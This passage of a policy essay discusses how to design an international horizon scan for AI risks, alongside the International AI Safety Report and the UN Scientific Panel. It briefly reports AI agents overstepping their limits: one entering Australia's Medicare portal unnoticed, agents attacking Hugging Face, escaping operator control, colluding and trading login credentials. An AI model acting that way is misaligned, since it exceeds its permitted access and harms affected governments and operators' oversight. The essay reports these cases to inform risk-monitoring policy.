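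The recommendations may have had an effect, but it is hard to trace because many organisations were recommending clearer liability rules and more safety research at the same time. The effect of a narrower proposal would be easier to trace. For example, if two governments set up a contact point for AI incidents with the same name and opening hours as one in a published scan, the match would probably not be a coincidence.

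### The risk of advocacy

Governments could trust a scan less if it includes solutions. A country with large AI companies may accept a report that AI agents are entering foreign systems. But if the same report recommends that developers shut down agents at a foreign government's request, the country may see the whole report as an argument for its opponents' position and dismiss the evidence too.

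At their first meeting, some of the OECD's experts wanted to develop policy recommendations, while others wanted to settle the underlying values first. In November 2024, after Bengio had presented a draft of the first International AI Safety Report, they discussed the need to clearly separate reports on the science of AI from reports on policy responses.

A scanning team can reduce the problem by listing options with the evidence for and against each, without ranking them. Sutherland and colleagues listed 519 measures for COVID-19 and stressed that these were options to consider, not recommendations. Publishing so many options also makes it hard to accuse a team of promoting one of them.

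That answer is convincing for a long list, but the team still has to judge what goes on it. The pandemic team left out drugs and vaccines, and the 2014 team left out payments to landowners and measures to change what consumers buy. Both teams had sensible reasons. With AI, some governments would object if a team included a temporary halt to testing the most capable agents, and others if it didn't. The team needs a published rule, such as including any response that a government or recognised specialist has seriously proposed. Governments could then argue about the rule instead of the team's motives.

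Evidence can also create an unofficial ranking. If one option has ten studies behind it and another has none, most readers will prefer the first, even though the second may lack studies only because it is new. The list should therefore distinguish options that nobody has tested from those that failed a test. Because a total score would also rank the options, the team in the worked example should publish only its scores for each scenario and let governments apply their own probabilities.

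International assessments can cover responses at length. *Ecosystems and Human Well-being* (Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, 2005) devoted a whole volume to them and observed that how people make a decision, and who takes part, influences which response they choose. Officials from countries with and without large AI companies should therefore help to compile the list of possible responses, because each group is likely to suggest options that the other would leave out.

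## Designing a scan that adds to the international reports

A team should find out what governments can already read about transnational AI risks before deciding how to scan for them. The table compares how the two assessments and three earlier exercises treat eight of these risks. The earlier exercises are the UN's Pulse Check survey, the OECD's ten priority risks, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

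"In depth" means that a report has a section or long passage on the risk, or that a survey or list has a separate item for it. "Mentioned" means that the risk appears briefly or as part of a broader item. The marks for the International AI Safety Report are based on its headings and executive summary, so its chapters may still mention a risk marked "absent".

| Transnational risk | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Pulse Check, 2024 | OECD priorities, 2024 | Delphi study, 2025 |
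|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with AI help | In depth | In depth | Mentioned | In depth | In depth |
| Disinformation from abroad | In depth | In depth | In depth | In depth | In depth |
| AI agents that escape their operators' control | In depth | In depth | In depth | In depth | In depth |
| Pathogens designed with AI help | In depth | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Agents from different companies colluding or clashing | Absent | Mentioned | In depth | Absent | In depth |
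| Military use of AI | Absent | Absent | In depth | Absent | Mentioned |
| Scams in languages that safeguards miss | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Sudden loss of a foreign model that many countries depend on | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |

### Gaps and duplications

Cyberattacks, disinformation and runaway agents already get plenty of attention. Both assessments explain, for example, that AI can find software flaws and that attackers and defenders can both use this ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Reporting the same ability in a 2027 scan would waste readers' time.

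But a team shouldn't exclude these subjects altogether, because a government can read about a type of risk and still not know that a case has occurred. Every column has "in depth" for agents that escape control, yet the Australian government did not know for 84 days that such an agent had entered its Medicare portal. For well-covered risks, a scan should therefore still accept items, but only those that report a specific new event or method.

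The clearest gaps are the loss of a shared foreign model and scams in neglected languages, which no source in the table covers in depth. The Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. It also notes that a country could coerce others by withdrawing computing power. It does not examine which hospitals or tax offices would stop working first, or how long they would need to switch to another model. Procurement officials know some of this, and the people running a scan could ask them.

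AI translation errors can affect other countries in ways that are easy to miss. The Panel cites research in which machine translation from or into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis". A clinic relying on such a translation could, in principle, fail to report a smallpox case that every other country needs to know about.

The gap on military AI is different because the Panel's mandate excludes the subject. A scan that included it would need secret information and would annoy several governments. A sensible compromise is to include military AI only where it affects civilian systems, such as when an AI agent built for an army spreads to a port's computers.

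An empty cell is not evidence that a risk is serious, of course. Some risks get little attention because they are small.

The Panel also lists gaps in its evidence, and a scan can help with only some of them. Asking 25 experts what they have noticed will not settle whether AI raises national productivity or how it affects jobs, energy and water. Answering those questions will take better statistics and several years. A scan is more useful for gaps where an early case would be informative, such as the misuse of biology by non-state actors, harm along the AI supply chain, or how individual habits with chatbots add up to changes across a society.

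### How old the evidence gets

The age of a report's newest evidence depends on how long the writers take to publish after their cut-off and how long readers wait for the next edition.

| Edition | Newest evidence | Published | Replaced | Age at publication | Age when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | February 2026 | 55 days | About 14 months |
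| International AI Safety Report, second | End of November 2025 | February 2026 | February 2027, if the yearly rhythm holds | 2 to 3 months | 14 to 15 months |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | 28 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | By May 2027 | 34 days | About 11 months |

Between the publication of the first International AI Safety Report (date from Bengio, 2025) and the release of its successor, the first report's newest evidence was about eight months old on average. The equivalent figure for the UN report is about six months. Most of the evidence in both reports is older.

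The next edition came out 14 months after the first edition's cut-off. The first edition took less than two of those months to publish, and readers spent the other 12 waiting for the next one. Publishing something between editions would therefore help much more than faster drafting, which could save less than two months.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved able to find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. This was about four months too late for the second International AI Safety Report, but the UN Panel happened to publish 12 weeks afterwards and described it in detail.

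The other two events came too late for the Panel's report. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, three weeks after the newest data in the report and 13 days before publication. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face ten days after publication, and the Panel responded to that attack with a brief in September. The first annual report that could cover the Medicare case is due in spring 2027, more than ten months after the event, though one of the teams could cover it sooner in a shorter document.

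A later cut-off would not have been enough to include the Medicare case, though. OpenAI itself noticed the access only in August, so even a report published on 30 June and current to that day would have missed it. A scan has to publish more often than the assessments and use sources that they don't have.

### Two tracks

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), the best-known proposal for dividing this work, predates the UN Panel. It drew on a July 2024 workshop held by the Oxford Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and it argued that no single process can include every government, follow the technology closely and stay scientifically independent. Governments that help write a report are more likely to accept it, but they slow it down and may weaken its findings. A narrow report on advanced AI can be quick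 and technical, but many countries care more about access to AI than about the risks of the most advanced systems.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC's climate reports. Independent scientists would publish a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent home outside the UN. The two teams could share advisers, hold joint events and sign an agreement on how the UN would use the independent report. But neither team should have to wait for the other, and nobody should press them to make their findings agree.

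The division of subjects has worked out roughly as hoped. The narrower scope of the second International AI Safety Report removed some duplication, but the table shows that much remains on cyberattacks, disinformation and loss of control.

The division of methods has not happened. The UN Panel is a group of independent scientists who report every year, and governments do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against almost exactly this design. They feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the material on AI risks and still not win the support that governments give to a text they have negotiated. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating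 experts. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence.

The fear of dilution looks half right so far. The Panel gives pathogens little more than a paragraph, but it moved much faster than the proposal assumed a UN body could, and its brief on the Hugging Face attack was narrow and technical. It is too early to say whether governments will disregard findings they did not approve.

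The International AI Safety Report does not have a permanent host either. According to Bengio, the UK government agreed in January 2025 to run the report's secretariat until the participating countries found one. The UK AI Security Institute was still running it, alongside a Canadian institute, when the second edition came out. Pouget and colleagues had considered three possible hosts. They rated the OECD as competent but not fully inclusive, and the network of national AI safety institutes as politically robust but weak on inclusion. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, well on independence and inclusion but considered its funding uncertain.

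Others would prefer one centre to two tracks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Chinese and international experts wrote for the World Internet Conference, treats fragmentation as a main problem and proposes a UN-centred framework. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led that project and also co-wrote the two-track paper, so the two ideas are evidently not complete opposites. One body can coordinate the response to AI risks while several look for them. A single centre for horizon scanning would be a mistake, because no other body would be looking for the risks it missed.

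### Four ways of collecting the data

A separate question is whether the UN or its member states should gather the evidence. After the General Assembly created the Panel, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University described four approaches it could take to AI risk in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The last column of the table includes her reservations about the first three approaches. The reservation about shared data is an inference.

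| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | IPCC | Can overlook local conditions |
| UN assessment of each country | UN | UN | Monitoring of food insecurity | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| National self-assessment | States | States, then the UN combines the results | Epidemic and nuclear risks | Late, incomplete or uneven reports |
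| Shared data | UN | States | World Bank climate data portal | Useful only to states with analysts |

She expected the Panel to begin with a global assessment and add national ones over time, perhaps with help from an observatory at the OECD or UNESCO. The Panel did begin with a global assessment. Its published next steps include briefs and consultations but no country-by-country assessment, so the rest of her forecast remains untested.

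National self-assessment can miss serious incidents, as the Medicare case shows. If the UN had asked Australia in July 2026 to list its AI incidents, Australia would have unknowingly left out the most important one. For many transnational risks, the developer or its country will see the problem before the affected country does, so a UN form sent only to affected countries will miss those risks.

The Global Observatory article also suggests that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk, which is reasonable for risks such as biased hiring software but not for attacks and scams from abroad. A criminal can use an AI model to defraud people in a country where hardly anyone uses one, and the police there may be less prepared for this kind of fraud.

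A horizon scan can adopt the part of national reporting that takes the least effort by asking one or two people in each country to send in unusual observations, without asking their governments for a full assessment. These observations wouldn't be comparable between countries, but a scan doesn't need them to be. Fournier-Tombs's point about comparing one year with the next is more relevant, because a team that changes its categories with each scan can't tell whether a risk is growing.

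### The case for deliberate overlap

Both proposals aim to avoid duplication, but there is a good argument for some duplication, because a finding is more convincing when two independent groups notice it.

Suppose that 10% of the signals a scan considers point to real risks, and that a panel lists 60% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. A listed signal then has a 40% chance of being real. If a second, independent panel also lists it, the chance rises to 80%. If the second panel instead copies the first one's verdict half of the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance rises only to about 49%.

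The two assessments are closer to the copying case, because they share several people and one cites the other. Having different authors would not fully solve the problem if they used the same evidence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. That paper and Oweke focus on the Panel's independence from companies and states. A limited search found no commentary from 2026 mainly about overlap between the two reports.

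Overlap also lets a team estimate how many issues it missed, which matters more for scanning. Suppose two panels each list 15 issues, and five issues appear on both lists. The second panel found a third of the first panel's issues. If its 15 issues are also a third of all the issues that exist, there must be about 45. The two lists contain 25 different issues, so both panels would have missed about 20.

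Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It is less reliable for AI risks because both panels will tend to find the issues that are easiest to spot, which makes the estimated total too low. Even a rough minimum would be an improvement, since Sutherland's review of his 2009 scan could not show how many important issues the panel had missed.

This kind of overlap has to be planned and paid for. The expense is worthwhile in a small scan with two separate panels, but it would be hard to justify for a third global assessment of cyberattacks.

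### What to collect

The gaps stated in the two reports are a good place to start, but a team that looked only there would be limited to subjects the reports already identify. One solution is to reserve about half of the places on the first list for signals that fit a stated gap and leave the rest open to any signal.

The team should also check which subjects the assessments will cover next. The Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and perhaps on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. The team should still collect signals on those subjects, but send them directly to the people writing the brief. Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so their writers have more reason to want leads that someone has already checked.

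Admitting unpublished signals is the most important choice, because neither assessment can do it. The team needs rules for admitting them, or the scan will fill up with rumours. Each signal should come with a date, a place and a description of how the sender learned of it. Someone other than the sender should then see the underlying record, such as a log file, a police statement or a recorded call. The biodiversity body IPBES is a partial precedent. According to Pouget and colleagues, it accepts government reports, other material without peer review, and the knowledge of indigenous and local communities when it judges them relevant and credible.

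Company secrets need more care. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from AI developers and remove sensitive details before passing it on. For a scan, an intermediary could tell the panel that an agent at one company had entered a foreign government's system, without naming the company. But the affected government can't protect itself without the details, so the intermediary should tell it everything immediately, whatever the panel later decides about the signal.

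The team can use the categories of the International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) so that readers can find the matching chapter. It should assign them only after the experts have scored the issues, because people would tend to think of risks that already have a category if the form asked for one at the start. It should also add a category for issues that fit none of the three. Some issues could fit more than one, such as collusion between two companies' agents, which might be a malfunction, a systemic risk or both.

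### Who takes part

The scan's panel should exclude members of the UN Panel and the writers and senior advisers of the International AI Safety Report. They know the published evidence better than almost anyone, but a scan looks for what is missing from it. Excluding them also makes any agreement between the scan and the reports more meaningful.

People from AI companies should take part, since they see things that nobody else does. Oweke points out that four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for American technology companies, and he doubts that the Panel can avoid their employers' influence. A scan can easily separate proposing issues from scoring them, so a company employee can propose any issue but should not score one that involves their employer or a direct competitor.

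A scan needs a regionally balanced panel, but that isn't enough. The UN Panel has members from every region and still reports that most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries. A scan can reduce the shortage of written evidence from elsewhere by recruiting correspondents who see incidents in their jobs, such as fraud investigators at mobile-money companies, hospital IT staff and court interpreters. They should be able to write in their own language, and the organisers should pay those whose employers won't give them the time.

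A university or an international scientific body would be a safer host for a scan than a UN agency. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates as donor money shrinks, so an agency that hosts a scan could easily use it against another. Judging by its ratings, the International Science Council is better suited to a scan than to a large annual assessment, because a scan is cheap and depends heavily on who takes part.

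### Confidence and recipients

A scan should report separately how sure the experts are that something happened and how important they think it could be. An entry on AI agents trading login credentials might record that two people had seen the log file, so the event is fairly certain, but that the scores for its importance ranged from 200 to 900. A single label such as "medium confidence" would hide that the experts disagreed only about the event's importance.

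A scan should also publish its participants' disagreements. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN Panel smoothed over the differences among its 40 members, although its mandate includes documenting them. The organisers of a scan have less excuse, because they don't need anyone's agreement to publish. Two sentences from the most sceptical participant under each issue would be enough.

Finally, the organisers should know before they start who will receive the results. The recipients should be people rather than institutions, because a report sent to a ministry's general inbox probably won't be passed on. A government worried by an issue on the list could ask the UN Panel to examine the published evidence on it, since the Panel says it is ready to take on tasks that member states set.

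Publishing a scan creates a new problem, because the assessments can cite published work. A rumour included in a scan could then appear in an assessment as if researchers had established it. The team should mark every issue as a lead for investigation, and assessment writers should cite a scan only as evidence that experts had noticed a possible issue.

### Objections

A fair objection to adding a scan is that it would overburden the small group of experts who already work on the international reports. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest International AI Safety Report alone. Few people understand the most capable AI agents and work neither for an AI company nor on one of the reports.

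A scan needs far less of experts' time than the international assessments do. If 24 people each spend 30 hours on it and 40 correspondents each spend three, the total is 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. Much of that work doesn't require AI expertise. In Sutherland's scans, non-specialists do most of the checking, and a retired detective may be better than a computer scientist at judging whether a reported scam is real. If the organisers still can't find enough people without taking them from the assessments, they should make the scan smaller.

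A more serious objection is that speculative findings could weaken a consensus report. The assessments have authority because they stay close to the evidence. If a scan published under the same name warned of ten dangers and eight did not occur, opponents of AI regulation would cite those eight for years to discredit the assessments.

Experience in other fields suggests keeping the scan separate from the international reports. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed research and needs 195 governments to approve its summaries, a process too slow and restrictive for a list of early signals. Outside work can still influence such a body. According to Pouget and colleagues, the UK government commissioned the Stern Review of the economics of climate change independently of the UN, and UN processes took up its findings after it came out in 2006. The Stern Review was a large economic study, not a scan,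 so it shows only that a document can influence the UN without a formal link to it.

Biodiversity is a closer comparison. Sutherland's annual lists are separate from the IPBES assessments, which take about three years each, so IPBES had nothing to correct when some of the issues he listed never emerged. An AI scan should likewise have its own name and authors, and it should not share a press conference with either international AI assessment.

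A separate scan carries no official authority, so officials may ignore it. That is probably a better risk to take than losing a government's trust in the assessments, since a government that has lost that trust will not help anyone.

### A worked plan

The following plan is illustrative, and nobody has announced such a scan. It assumes that the UN Panel will publish its next report by 1 May 2027 and again include data up to 34 days before publication. The report's data cut-off would then fall around 28 March, so the scan would have to come out before then.

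Two panels of 12 people work on the same question, with no contact between the panels. At least 14 of the 24 members come from outside Europe and North America, and no more than four work for AI companies. The organisers divide 40 correspondents between the panels at random.

| Date | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January to 5 February 2027 | Panel members each submit three signals and correspondents one | About 50 issues per panel, after merging duplicates |
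| 8–12 February | Members score the issues privately, and each may rescue one | About 20 issues per panel |
| 15–26 February | Two members who did not propose an issue check it | Half a page for and against each issue |
| 1–3 March | Online workshops, then a second private scoring | Ten issues per panel |
| 9 March | The organisers compare the lists and brief the recipients | A four-page private note |
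| 23 March | Publication | Both lists, all scores, the rejected issues and known responses to each listed issue |
| September 2027 | A second scan with half of the members replaced | New lists, before governments' target date for a framework on AI risk |
| March 2028 | Outsiders review the first scan | What became of the listed and rejected issues |

The private note goes to one named official in each of 20 governments and to the secretariats of both assessments. The officials have until 30 April to say whether they will investigate each issue, pass it to someone else or drop it, and to give a one-sentence reason for each decision. The two weeks between the note and publication give companies and governments time to fix any security hole that the list would reveal. If a correspondent reports an ongoing attack, the organisers warn the victim the same day and leave the scoring until later.

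The organisers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If more than half of the 20 issues in March are ones that either assessment already treats in depth, the scan has repeated the reports, and the organisers should cancel the September round or replace the people who proposed the issues.
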